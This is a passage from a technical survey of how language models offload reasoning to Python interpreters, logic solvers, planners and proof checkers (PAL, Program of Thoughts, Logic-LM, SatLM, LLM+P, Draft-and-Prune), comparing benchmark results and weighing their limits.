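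PAL has two precursors. One is the calculator that Wei and colleagues, among others, attached to language models to correct the arithmetic in a chain of thought. The other is semantic parsing, the older practice of translating sentences into a formal language, such as a database query language. Most of these formal languages serve one narrow purpose. Gao and colleagues describe PAL as a very general form of semantic parsing that translates into Python. Python can handle dates, lists and loops as well as arithmetic, and language models are trained on a great deal of it.

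### From worked examples to a printed answer

PAL changes the prompt but not the model. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places it in an early phase of tool use, before developers began training models to call tools. Each worked example in a chain-of-thought prompt ends with the answer, whereas each example in a PAL prompt pairs a question xᵢ with a short program tᵢ and omits the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The program contains the lines `tennis_balls = 5`, `bought_balls = 2 * 3` and `answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls`, but not the results 6 and 11.

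For word problems, the prompt had eight such examples, followed by the new question. The model was Codex, an OpenAI system with extra training on code. It continued the text with a program of the same kind, which Python ran once to print the answer. The result never went back to the model, whereas many later systems run code repeatedly while the model reasons.

On GSM8K, Codex scored 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. Taking the most common answer from 40 sampled solutions to each problem narrowed the gap, with chain of thought scoring 78.0% and PAL 80.4%. Current models solve nearly all of these problems without a program, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the method.

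Attaching a calculator to Codex raised its score by only 2.3 points, about a third of PAL's improvement. The calculator may have missed sums that the model wrote in an unexpected form, or writing code may have helped Codex set up some problems correctly, as in the bakery example.

The gains were larger on tasks that need careful bookkeeping. In one task, a question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. PAL raised the score on this task from 73.0% to 96.7%. The model decided which items were vegetables and listed their quantities, and Python added them up.

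On questions about dates, the score rose from 64.8% with chain of thought to 76.2% with PAL. In one question, Jane was born on the last day of February 2001, today is her sixteenth birthday, and the model must give tomorrow's date. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that February ends on the 28th but then answered February 29, 2017. With PAL, it wrote a program that added 24 hours to the date, and Python's calendar functions gave March 1.

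Some models did worse with PAL than with a chain of thought. On GSM8K, PAL lowered the score of text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model that was weak at programming, from 26.5% to 8.6%. It raised the score of its successor, text-davinci-002, from 46.9% to 65.8%, and that of text-davinci-003 from 65.3% to 69.8%. Google researchers had earlier tried having PaLM write Python for GSM8K, and it did worse than with a chain of thought. An interpreter therefore helps only if the model can write usable programs, and it helps less when the model already solves most of the problems in text.

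### Large numbers and absurd answers

Half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so it is a weak test of arithmetic. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-HARD, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. With a chain of thought, Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% (the paper's text gives 20.1%). With PAL, it fell only from 72.0% to about 61%.

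Codex might have failed in text because it could not do the arithmetic, or because the strange numbers led it to set up the problem differently. To find out, the team compared its steps on 25 questions with those on the altered versions. The steps were nearly identical in 16 cases, so the team attributes most of the drop to arithmetic.

This is probably right, but the count of 16 is generous. It includes a question about contact lenses at 10% off, where the model ignored the discount in the original and applied it in the altered version. In a case that the team did count as different, the model turned $2 off each of three baskets of food into a discount of 18 × 2 = $36. Large numbers evidently do sometimes change how the model sets up a problem, and an interpreter cannot correct that.

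Random numbers also make some of the questions absurd. In one, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. There are two fewer green cars than red ones and three times as many blue cars as green ones, and the rest are yellow. Codex answered in text that there were −55,828,829 yellow cars. It had followed the same steps as for the original question but subtracted incorrectly. A program would give the correct result of the subtraction, −46,593,607, which is still a negative number of cars.

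GSM-HARD counts such results as correct. Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, trained a model to mix code with written analysis. On a question where a plain program returned a negative number of cups, their model wrote that this made no sense. The model scored 70.1% on GSM8K but only 50.0% on GSM-HARD, which the team attributes to the model avoiding illogical answers. They recommend that researchers stop using GSM-HARD until someone corrects it.

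Another weakness of the answer key is that PAL's own programs produced most of it. GSM-HARD has 1,319 questions, too many to recalculate by hand. PAL had solved 71% of the originals, and for those the team put the new number into PAL's program and recorded the output as the correct answer. For most of the others, they sampled more programs until one solved the original question. A program can get the original question right through faulty reasoning, and the key would then contain the same mistake as PAL. The team checked 25 programs and found no such case.

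Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, found a more common fault. They checked 50 GSM-HARD questions that their own model had apparently got wrong, and in 25 the answer key was wrong because the program behind it still contained an old number. Their model scored 70.3% on GSM8K and 54.8% on GSM-HARD, but the GSM-HARD score rose to 63.3% when they counted the model's raw results, before it rounded fractions or dropped minus signs. They estimate that errors in the key explain the remaining 7 points, and conclude that GSM-HARD is not really hard and that models now cope well with large numbers.

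But their model also left the calculation to Python. The model's results suggest that large numbers rarely cause errors in the programs a model writes, but they are little evidence of whether models can do the arithmetic themselves. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models made more arithmetic errors as the numbers grew. The flaws in GSM-HARD make it a poor measure of exactly how much PAL helps, but they are very unlikely to account for a gap of 38 points.

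### Code as working notes

PAL makes two changes at once, since the model writes code instead of ordinary sentences and Python does the calculation. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the examples in the prompt. Codex then scored as follows on GSM8K, in percent:

| What the model writes | What works out the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | Model | 19.7 |
| Chain of thought | Model | 65.6 |
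| Program, then the answer | Model | 23.2 |
| Program in a single line | Python | 47.8 |
| Program with single-letter names | Python | 59.0 |
| Program with single-letter names and comments | Python | 69.0 |
| Normal PAL program | Python | 72.0 |

Variable names don't affect what a Python program computes. If `loaves_returned` becomes `d` throughout the bakery program, the result is still 74. Yet Codex scored about 13 points lower with single-letter names, and adding comments that explained what each letter stood for recovered most of the loss. The names must therefore help the model write the right program, probably by letting it keep track of what each quantity measures.

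The single-line programs support the same conclusion. Python evaluates `5 + 2 + 2` as easily as it runs six lines with named totals, but Codex did far worse when it had to write the whole solution as one expression. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed nearly the same method at about the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and found the same two effects. Single-letter names lowered their GSM8K score from 71.6% to 60.2%, and asking for a single equation lowered it to 45.8%. So the model benefits from writing intermediate steps even when it does none of the arithmetic. The program serves as the model's working notes as well as Python's instructions, so PAL mostly moves the chain of thought into code.

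When Codex itself had to give the result of the program it wrote, it scored 23.2%, barely better than with no steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that language models can be excellent at planning a solution but cannot execute the plan. The test was too harsh to support such a broad conclusion. The answer came directly after the program in the examples, so Codex had to work out every intermediate value without writing any down. It scored 65.6% with a chain of thought, where it could write each value as it went.

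### The comparison with newer models

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning*, ran a fairer version of this test. Each model solved problems in three ways. It reasoned in ordinary language, it wrote a program and traced the execution in writing, or it left the same program for Python to run. The 1,113 problems covered 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, finding shortest paths, and integer programming, which means choosing whole numbers that give the best result within certain limits. Six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, tried every problem three times. Two stronger models worked on a sample of 350 problems, though the team could not score all of their responses:

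| Method | Six models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 17.2% | 149 of 350 | 174 of 330 |
| Model traces its own program | 17.4% | 145 of 350 | 116 of 158 |
| Python runs the program | 48.8% | 175 of 324 | 107 of 138 |

For the six models, writing code made no difference by itself. The gap between the first two methods was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Having Python run the program added 31.47 points. This second gap is the difference between two kinds of case:

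33.08% (only Python right) − 1.61% (only the model's trace right) = 31.47%

The 1.61% is an upper limit on how often a model corrected a faulty program while tracing it, because the model may sometimes have ignored the program and solved the problem directly. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment by Song, Yue and Zhang, running the code in Python also worked better than having models trace their own code.

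The gain depends heavily on the task. It was largest, at 53 points, on a group that included integer programming and route planning. The programs could use libraries with ready-made methods for such problems, and a model can't trace the steps inside a library whose code it can't see. On ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting tasks, all three methods scored 0.0%. These models can surely write a program that sorts a list, so the zeros probably result from how the tasks describe the output or how the team scored it.

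GPT-5.4 gained about 11 points from Python, or 7 if we count the 26 unscored programs as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have gained 25 points over ordinary language, but the team scored only 138 of its 350 programs. If the rest were failures, Claude did much better in ordinary language, with 174 correct answers, compared with 107 in Python. The same problem affects Grok Code Fast 1, a model specialized in programming, which got 167 problems right in ordinary language and 159 with Python. The experiment is strong evidence that an interpreter helps weaker models with long calculations, but it provides little evidence of how much one helps the strongest models.

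Tong and colleagues also asked whether programs leave out useful information that explanations in words contain. They had models translate their programs into ordinary language, then gave them each question with the translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with its original explanation in words. The team found no significant difference between translated programs and original explanations, and inferred that code keeps the information that matters. But in a further test with Haiku, the translations did worse than the original explanations for every number of examples the team tried, so some information may have been lost, perhaps in the translation.

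They also prove that code is at least as good a representation as language, but the proof assumes that a verbal solution contains everything in the program plus irrelevant variation in wording, which is most of what it should establish.

### Equations, tables and lines that Python cannot run

Chen, Ma and colleagues applied their method, Program of Thoughts, to questions about company accounts, where figures often run into the millions. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, Codex scored 40.4% with a chain of thought and 64.5% with a program. GPT-4, a much better model, still improved from 58.2% to 74.0%.

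Python can do algebra too. In one of their examples, someone puts $20,000 in a bank, and after three years compound interest would yield $1,000 more than simple interest. To find the rate x, we have to solve

20,000(1 + x)³ = 20,000(1 + 3x) + 1,000

A model working in text would have to solve this cubic equation itself. In Program of Thoughts, the model writes code that names the two sums, states how they are related, and calls SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy solves the equation and finds a rate of about 12.6%, so the model doesn't need a method for solving it. Logic solvers and planners extend this idea to problems where the model only states the conditions.

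On AQuA, the multiple-choice algebra problems, Codex with Program of Thoughts did best on equations, repeated calculations and counting combinations. On simple arithmetic, probability and geometry, it did about as well as with a chain of thought. Some questions needed another step after the program had run. For example, Python might calculate that two trains meet after 2.05 hours when the answer options are times of day. The researchers had the language model convert the result and pick the matching option, which it could get wrong.

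Chen and colleagues also examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of them the model had given a variable the wrong value, for example by taking the wrong figure from a table. In 33% it had the right values but combined them wrongly, and in 15% it made both mistakes. The other 5% were correct. None of the mistakes were in arithmetic, since Python had done all of it. Tong and colleagues found similar failures. About 70% of the failed programs ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer.

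Some steps have no obvious Python equivalent. Suppose a table lists cities and their populations, and someone asks how many people live in the European ones. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can add up a column, but the table doesn't include continents. *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (2022) introduces Binder, a method that lets a program call a language model for the missing information. The model identifies the European cities, and the database software adds up their populations. In the paper, Codex both writes the programs and answers these calls.

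*Chain of Code* (2023) goes further by letting the model write lines that no interpreter can run. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* that Python runs the lines it can and the language model simulates the rest. For the question about vegetables, a program might contain the line `is_vegetable("cabbage")`, even though that function is undefined. The model supplies the value `True`, and Python continues from there. With PAL, the model has to classify items as vegetables or not while it writes the program.

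Binder and Chain of Code make programs useful for questions that depend on general knowledge, for which Chen, Ma and colleagues thought their own method unsuitable. However, the interpreter no longer guarantees that the whole calculation is carried out correctly. If the model puts Istanbul in the wrong group, the answer will be wrong even though the interpreter adds the numbers correctly.

### Why the answer follows from the program

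With a chain of thought, the model draws its answer y from a distribution that depends on both the question x and the steps t, P(y | x, t). Nothing makes it use the steps. With PAL, the answer is

y = run(t)

where t is now the program. The question can affect the answer only by affecting the program. Lanham's team needed experiments to find out whether a model's answer depended on its steps. With a program, anyone can change a line, run it again and see exactly what difference the line makes. If changing the 93 in the bakery program to 83 didn't raise the answer by ten, there would be something wrong with Python.

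This applies only to the lines that Python executes. Comments and names can mislead a reader as much as any chain of thought. The copy of GSM-HARD in *Bud Eval Datasets* contains a program that begins with a description, taken from the original question, of a worker named Eliza who earns $10 an hour. Only the code has the new wage of $1,616,598 an hour. Python skips the description and calculates that Eliza earns $74,363,508 in a 45-hour week.

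The program also doesn't show how the model came to write it, so the doubts about whether models reason still apply. In the bakery problem, the model may have worked out what happens to each group of loaves, or it may have adapted a program for a similar problem in its training data. It may even have arrived at 74 first and then written code that gives 74. A program containing only `answer = 74` would have produced the same answer without showing how to solve the problem.

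Variable names affect the program a model writes, even though they make no difference to Python. A hint in the prompt could presumably affect the program too, as hints affect answers in ordinary language, without leaving any sign in the code. The bakery program adds the returned loaves where the chain of thought subtracted them, and nothing in the code shows why.

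## Handing the inference to a logic solver, planner or proof checker

Ann, Bo and Cal arrive one at a time. Ann arrives before Bo, and Cal is not last. Must Bo be last? To answer with an ordinary Python program, a language model has to devise a method, such as looping over the possible orders and testing each one. With a logic solver, the model only writes down the facts and the question, and the solver finds the steps. Logic solvers do for whole sets of conditions what SymPy did for a single equation in the compound-interest problem.

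Let a, b and c be the positions of Ann, Bo and Cal, with 1 for first and 3 for last. The puzzle then becomes three constraints:

- a, b and c are different whole numbers from 1 to 3
- a < b
- c ≠ 3

To find out whether Bo *must* be last, we add the opposite, b ≠ 3, and see whether any arrangement satisfies all the constraints. There are only six orders to check:

| Order of arrival | Ann before Bo? | Cal not last? | Bo not last? |
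|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bo, Cal | yes | no | yes |
| Ann, Cal, Bo | yes | yes | no |
| Bo, Ann, Cal | no | no | yes |
| Bo, Cal, Ann | no | yes | yes |
| Cal, Ann, Bo | yes | yes | no |
| Cal, Bo, Ann | no | yes | yes |

No row has three yeses. Bo therefore cannot avoid being last if the premises are true, and the answer is yes. For Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, a model could write the puzzle like this:

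```
from z3 import Ints, Solver, Distinct

ann, bo, cal = Ints("ann bo cal")
s = Solver()
s.add(Distinct(ann, bo, cal))
for person in (ann, bo, cal):
    s.add(person >= 1, person <= 3)
s.add(ann < bo)    # Ann arrives before Bo
s.add(cal != 3)    # Cal is not last
s.add(bo != 3)     # the opposite of what we want to prove
print(s.check())
```

Z3 prints `unsat`, short for unsatisfiable. It can reach this result without listing the orders. Since a is at least 1 and b is larger, b must be 2 or 3, and the last constraint leaves only 2. Then a is 1 and c is 3, which contradicts c ≠ 3. The code doesn't spell out these deductions.

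The same method shows when the premises leave a question open. To test whether Ann must be first, we add a ≠ 1. The order Cal, Ann, Bo remains, so she need not be first. If we add a = 1 instead, the order Ann, Cal, Bo remains, so she may be. We should also check that the premises alone allow at least one order, because if they contradict each other, no order remains whatever we add, and any conclusion would seem to follow.

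### Four systems from 2023

Four research groups connected language models to solvers in this way within about ten months. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) mainly wanted explanations that really produce the answer, and described their method in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used different solvers for different kinds of problem, while *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a single solver, Z3, for every problem. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) focused on first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some of the things in a domain.

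| System | What the model writes | What works out the answer | Repair or vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Subquestions in words, with code in Python, Datalog (a language of facts and rules) or a planning language | An interpreter, a planner or a set of rules about family relations | Optional vote among 40 samples |
| Logic-LM | Facts and rules, first-order logic, or two kinds of constraint | Pyke, Prover9, python-constraint or Z3, depending on the problem | Model revises the code after an error message |
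| SatLM | Constraints in Python syntax | Z3 | Optional vote among 5 or 40 samples |
| LINC | First-order logic | Prover9 | Vote among 10 samples |

Ye and colleagues divide the work into parsing the problem, planning the steps and executing them. In a chain of thought, the model does all three. With PAL, Python takes over execution, but the model still has to plan. With SatLM, the solver does both the planning and the execution. For example, if x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, a PAL program has to contain a correct calculation of x, such as (3 + 1) / 2, while a SatLM program contains the two equations unchanged.

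Having Codex write constraints for Z3 to solve should help most when the steps of a solution aren't clear from the problem, and the team found that it did. On the whole of GSM8K, where problems usually give the steps in order, Codex scored 72.7% with Python programs and 71.8% with SatLM. On a subset whose solutions involve systems of equations, it scored 46.5% with a chain of thought, 43.4% with Python programs and 69.4% with SatLM. To separate the effect of the solver from that of stating the constraints, the team also had Codex write the constraints and solve them itself in words, and it scored 54.5%. Stating the constraints therefore accounts for about 8 of the 23 points by which SatLM beat the chain of thought, and Z3 for the other 15. When Codex failed on constraints that Z3 solved, the cause was usually a wrong plan rather than an arithmetic error.

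A bad translation may give Z3 a problem with no solution, as when the feet in Tracy's wire problem weren't converted, or with more than one. SatLM gives no answer in either case, but a Python program usually prints a number anyway. On the problems with systems of equations, SatLM answered 90.0% of the questions and got 77.1% of those right. Python programs answered 95.8% and got 45.2% right.

Olausson and colleagues ran a similar control on logic problems. When their models wrote the formulas and then judged the conclusion themselves, they did no better than when they answered at once. Handing the same kind of formulas to the theorem prover Prover9 greatly improved accuracy on ProofWriter, where a model must decide from computer-generated facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. GPT-3.5 using a chain of thought did no better than chance when a proof needed more than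 one step. With Prover9, it scored 96.4% overall and GPT-4 scored 98.3%.

The advantage disappeared for GPT-4 on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural English. It scored 75.3% with a chain of thought and 72.5% with Prover9, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two methods failed on mostly different questions. At least one of them was wrong on 74 questions, and both were wrong on only 21, of which 16 were ambiguous or faulty. When the system with Prover9 answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the chain of thought. It also answered "uncertain" too often, because the translations tended to leave out information the prover needed. A user who can tolerate some missing answers but not wrong ones would therefore prefer the prover.

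Pan and colleagues reported how often the solver could run the model's code separately from how often the resulting answer was right. Their results with GPT-4, in percent and without repair, were:

| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Code that ran | Right answers when it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
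| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

When the code did not run, Logic-LM used the model's chain of thought instead, and its scores include those answers. This matters most for AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam. The solver correctly answered about 19.6% of these questions (32.6% × 60.0%). The chain of thought contributed the remaining 23 or so percentage points, which is more than half of the system's correct answers.

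The opposite problem occurred on PrOntoQA, a set of simple computer-generated deductions about fictional characters. GPT-4's code always ran, but about one answer in six was wrong, and the model did much better working in ordinary language. If the solver works correctly, those errors must come from the translation or from reading the result.

Repairing code after an error message made more of it run but hardly made it more accurate. On FOLIO, the share of GPT-4's code that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy on the code that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can help the model fix a missing bracket, but they don't show that it has reversed "above" and "below".

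Faithful Chain-of-Thought shows how broadly the word "solver" is used. In one problem, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The model writes down the two relationships, and a small program applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. Ye and colleagues object that here the solver only carries out steps the model has already arranged. Even so, removing the solver lowered Codex's accuracy by 19.4 points on these family problems and by 50.8 points on GSM8K. It raised accuracy by 2.9 points on short plans for a kitchen robot, probably because each line of the model's reasoning already named the next action.

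On StrategyQA, which contains questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, the method scored 63.0%, while an ordinary chain of thought scored 72.5%. These questions are hard mostly because they require recalling facts, which a solver can't do. Codex also made many syntax errors in Datalog, probably because its training data contained little of the language. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that, as with PAL, the code doesn't show how the model came to write it.

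### Planners

A planning problem has a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the solver must find a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five blocks, stacked from bottom to top in the order b1, b2, b4, b3, b5. The goal is to have b3 on b5, b1 on b2 and b4 on b1. GPT-4 proposed moving b5 to the table, b3 onto b5, b4 to the table and then b2 onto b5. The last move is illegal because b3 is already on b5.

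In LLM+P, the model instead translates the problem into PDDL, the standard language for planning software. A human expert writes a domain file once, listing the actions, the conditions for taking each one, and its effects. For each problem, the language model writes a new problem file describing the starting situation and the goal. For the five blocks, this file includes the starting facts `(on b5 b3)` and `(on-table b1)` and the goal `(on b1 b2)`. The planner Fast Downward then finds a plan, and the model translates it into English.

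Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 problems in each of seven domains. Counting any correct plan, even one longer than necessary, the success rates were:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone, with an example | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates with hoists | 25% | 85% |
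| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tires | 15% | 90% |

With only 20 problems per domain, the exact percentages are uncertain, but most of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Most of LLM+P's failures came from errors in the problem files. On the floor-tile problems, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the robots could not move and no plan existed. Without a worked example of a problem file, GPT-4 invented terms that the domain file did not contain, and the planner solved no problems in any domain.

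LLM+P leaves much of the work to a human expert, who writes the domain rules so that GPT-4 doesn't have to work them out. The planner needs these rules to rule out illegal moves. This approach is reasonable for a robot, whose builders know what it can do, but less helpful to someone planning a trip or a project, for which nobody has written a domain file.

### Letting the model propose and a checker reject

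Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, object to using language models only as translators because translation uses little of the extensive knowledge in these models about how people do things. They propose that the model guess a whole plan and that external checkers, called critics, test it. If a critic rejects the plan, the software sends the model feedback, which may include one or all of the faults, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every critic that tests correctness accepts the plan or when the attempts run out.

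In Blocks World, the critic was VAL, a program that checks PDDL plans. In the group's earlier tests, GPT-4 had solved about a third of these problems unaided. With VAL's feedback, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. It solved 70% of problems in a puzzle about delivering packages, but only about 10% of Blocks World problems disguised with misleading words. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, GPT-4 would solve more than 99% of the ordinary Blocks World problems within 15 attempts. It solved only 82%, so it seems to have kept failing on certain problems even when told what was wrong.

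A loop of this kind is sound, meaning that it never returns a plan that breaks the rules its critics check, however bad the model's guesses are. But it is not complete, meaning that it may fail to find a plan that exists, because the model may never guess it. Fast Downward is guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that using such a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient when the problem suits it.

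Their case for LLM-Modulo is that many problems don't suit a planner. A program that checks a trip's cost against the budget is easier to write than one that searches through all possible trips. Critics can also be added one by one, and a language model can judge softer qualities such as style. On a set of travel-planning problems, the best prompting methods had a success rate of 0.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The group reports that critics raised performance about sixfold within ten rounds. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, that would still be only about 4%, so the critics mostly rejected bad plans.

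The group argues that the critics have to be external because GPT-4 was poor at checking its own work. When it had to color the nodes of a network so that no two neighbors matched, criticizing its own solutions made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected correct ones. This was good evidence about GPT-4, but it doesn't support the general claim in the paper's title. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) reported in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that better prompting alone let models beat both earlier methods and human participants on planning tests including Blocks World. The group itself later found that o1-preview solved nearly all the undisguised problems, which also counts against that claim. External checking is still valuable for these models, because even when a model is right 98% of the time, users can't tell which of its plans are wrong without checking them.

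### Proof assistants

In mathematics, a proof assistant can act as the critic. Suppose someone wants to prove that Bo arrives last in the arrival puzzle. Somebody must be last, and it isn't Cal, by the second premise, or Ann, because Bo arrives after her, so it is Bo. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes these steps in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the premises, the definitions or something already proved.

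Z3 could find this argument itself. But Lean's language can express most of modern mathematics, and no procedure can settle every question it can express. Lean has tools that fill in routine steps, but people or a language model usually have to supply the main idea. The model therefore does most of the searching and the software checks the result, which is the reverse of Logic-LM. A model can submit thousands of bad proofs without harm, because Lean rejects them.

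Researchers often have the model work in ordinary language first. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, that turns an informal proof into a formal one for Isabelle, another proof assistant. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a program that makes deductions about geometric figures. Kambhampati and colleagues cite it as an example of proposing and checking. According to Yang and colleagues, it did better than the average contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad on plane geometry problems.

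Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the approach to other parts of mathematics, using Lean. It trained by reinforcement learning on a large collection of formal problems, and each proof that Lean accepted helped it find later ones. At the 2024 Olympiad it proved three of the six problems, including the one contestants found hardest, though it took up to three days on some of them. Mathematicians had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The result therefore shows what a model and a proof checker can do together when the formal statement is right, but not how well a model would have written that statement.

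### Code that runs and code that is right

Logic-LM did worst on AR-LSAT, where most of its code did not run. The questions are longer relatives of the arrival puzzle, with more people, more rules and several answer options. By March 2026, when Ni and colleagues published *Draft-and-Prune*, getting code to run was no longer the main difficulty. They had GPT-4o write one Z3 program for each of the 230 questions, with up to three rounds of repair after error messages:

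| Rounds of repair allowed | Programs that ran | Right answers when they ran | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

After two rounds of repair, 97% of the programs ran, but fewer than half of those gave the right answer. With so few questions, the drop after a third round may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that more repair makes the programs more faithful to the question.

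In Draft-and-Prune, the model first drafts a plan in ordinary language that lists the people or objects, the variables and how each rule should become a constraint, then writes a program from the plan. It does this 20 times, with different plans. The solver Z3 tests every answer option in each program. Since an exam question has exactly one correct option, a program that allows none or several must be wrong, and the system discards it. The system then chooses the most common answer among the remaining programs.

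In the arrival puzzle, this check can catch a missing premise but miss a reversed one. The question is who must be last, and the options are Ann, Bo and Cal. If the model omits the premise about Cal, either Bo or Cal could be last, so no option must be true and the system discards the program. But if the model reverses the other premise and puts Bo before Ann, the only possible orders are Bo, Cal, Ann and Cal, Bo, Ann. Ann is last in both, so the program gives exactly one answer and passes the check, even though the answer is wrong.

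The check removed far more bad programs than good ones. With a single attempt, GPT-4o produced a program that passed for only 44.6% of the questions, but 89.4% of those programs were right. With 20 attempts, it had at least one passing program for 89.6% of the questions, and the vote was right on 87.1% of those, which gives an overall accuracy of 78.0%. GPT-4's accuracy was similar, at 78.4% with the check, but only 45.1% without it. Sampling more programs and voting without the check did little to improve accuracy, because many of the extra programs were wrong too.

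Draft-and-Prune used about 125,000 tokens per question with 20 attempts, while a vote among 20 chains of thought used about 40,000 and scored 38.4%. Five attempts of Draft-and-Prune make a fairer comparison. They used about 31,000 tokens and scored 64.0%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

Newer models have less to gain from a solver. With ten attempts, Draft-and-Prune raised DeepSeek-R1 from 83.0% to 93.8%. Kimi-K2.5, a more recent model, scored 95.7% with an ordinary chain of thought and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. Ni and colleagues found that eight of the test's 230 questions had wrong answers in the key and another did not match its text, so a system that answered everything correctly would score about 96%. The test could therefore hardly have shown an improvement for Kimi-K2.5. Researchers would need harder questions and a more accurate answer key to find out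 whether a solver still helps the strongest models.

Checking that a program gives a single answer also relies on the exam format, in which each question has one right answer. An open question about a contract or a schedule may have several acceptable answers or none, so a program that allows several may be correct.

### Problems that do not suit a solver

Suppose the arrival puzzle had stated that Bo is *usually* last. The solver's input must specify whether Bo can come second today, but the sentence doesn't settle this. First-order logic has no direct way to express "usually", "fairly tall" or "probably". The model has to replace such words with something exact, and the solver's answer then depends on that choice. Pan and colleagues suggest connecting models to systems that attach weights or probabilities to rules, though they expect models to have trouble with these systems' more complicated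 grammar. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that starts with strict constraints for an SMT solver, such as Z3, and relaxes them when a question has no unique answer.

Unstated common knowledge causes a different problem. In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. Prover9 returned "uncertain" when checking whether Harry gains knowledge, because the formulas did not include the fact that Harry is a person, which any reader would assume. A solver uses only what it receives, so the model has to supply every such fact.

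Models can often supply premises that a problem leaves unstated. In a problem about chickens and cows, Codex correctly took "animals" to mean both together. On BoardgameQA, a set of logic problems that require some background knowledge, SatLM scored 79.4%, compared with 60.7% for chain of thought. But a model that adds premises may add false ones, and the solver will treat them as true. Olausson and colleagues point out that supplying premises is harder for longer texts, because more of their meaning is implicit.

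Even a perfect translation may leave the solver with too much work. Three people can arrive in 6 orders and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion. Solvers avoid listing them all by drawing consequences from the constraints, as Z3 can with the arrival puzzle, but no known method is fast on every problem of this kind. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this growth in possibilities among the main weaknesses of solver-based methods. The growth affected LLM+P, which found the shortest plan for only 20% of the cocktail problems within 200 seconds, although it solved all of them when it accepted longer plans. It has hardly affected the AR-LSAT exam puzzles, where one of the 4,600 programs that GPT-4o wrote exceeded the 30-second limit.

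In first-order logic, a suitable prover will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows from the premises. If it doesn't follow, the prover may search forever, and no general method can tell in advance which will happen. So when a prover reaches its time limit without finding a proof, the conclusion may still follow. The arrival puzzle avoids this problem because each person can be in only one of three positions, which also makes it possible to check the solver's answer by hand.

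## Errors in translating the problem and reporting the result

In the arrival puzzle, Ann arrives before Bo, Cal is not last, and the question is whether Bo must be last. Suppose a language model writes the second premise for Z3 as `cal != 1` (Cal is not first) instead of `cal != 3`. The order Ann, Bo, Cal now satisfies every constraint, including the added one that Bo is not last, so Z3 prints `sat`, meaning that Bo need not be last. This result is correct for the constraints Z3 received, but under the puzzle's original premises Bo must be last.

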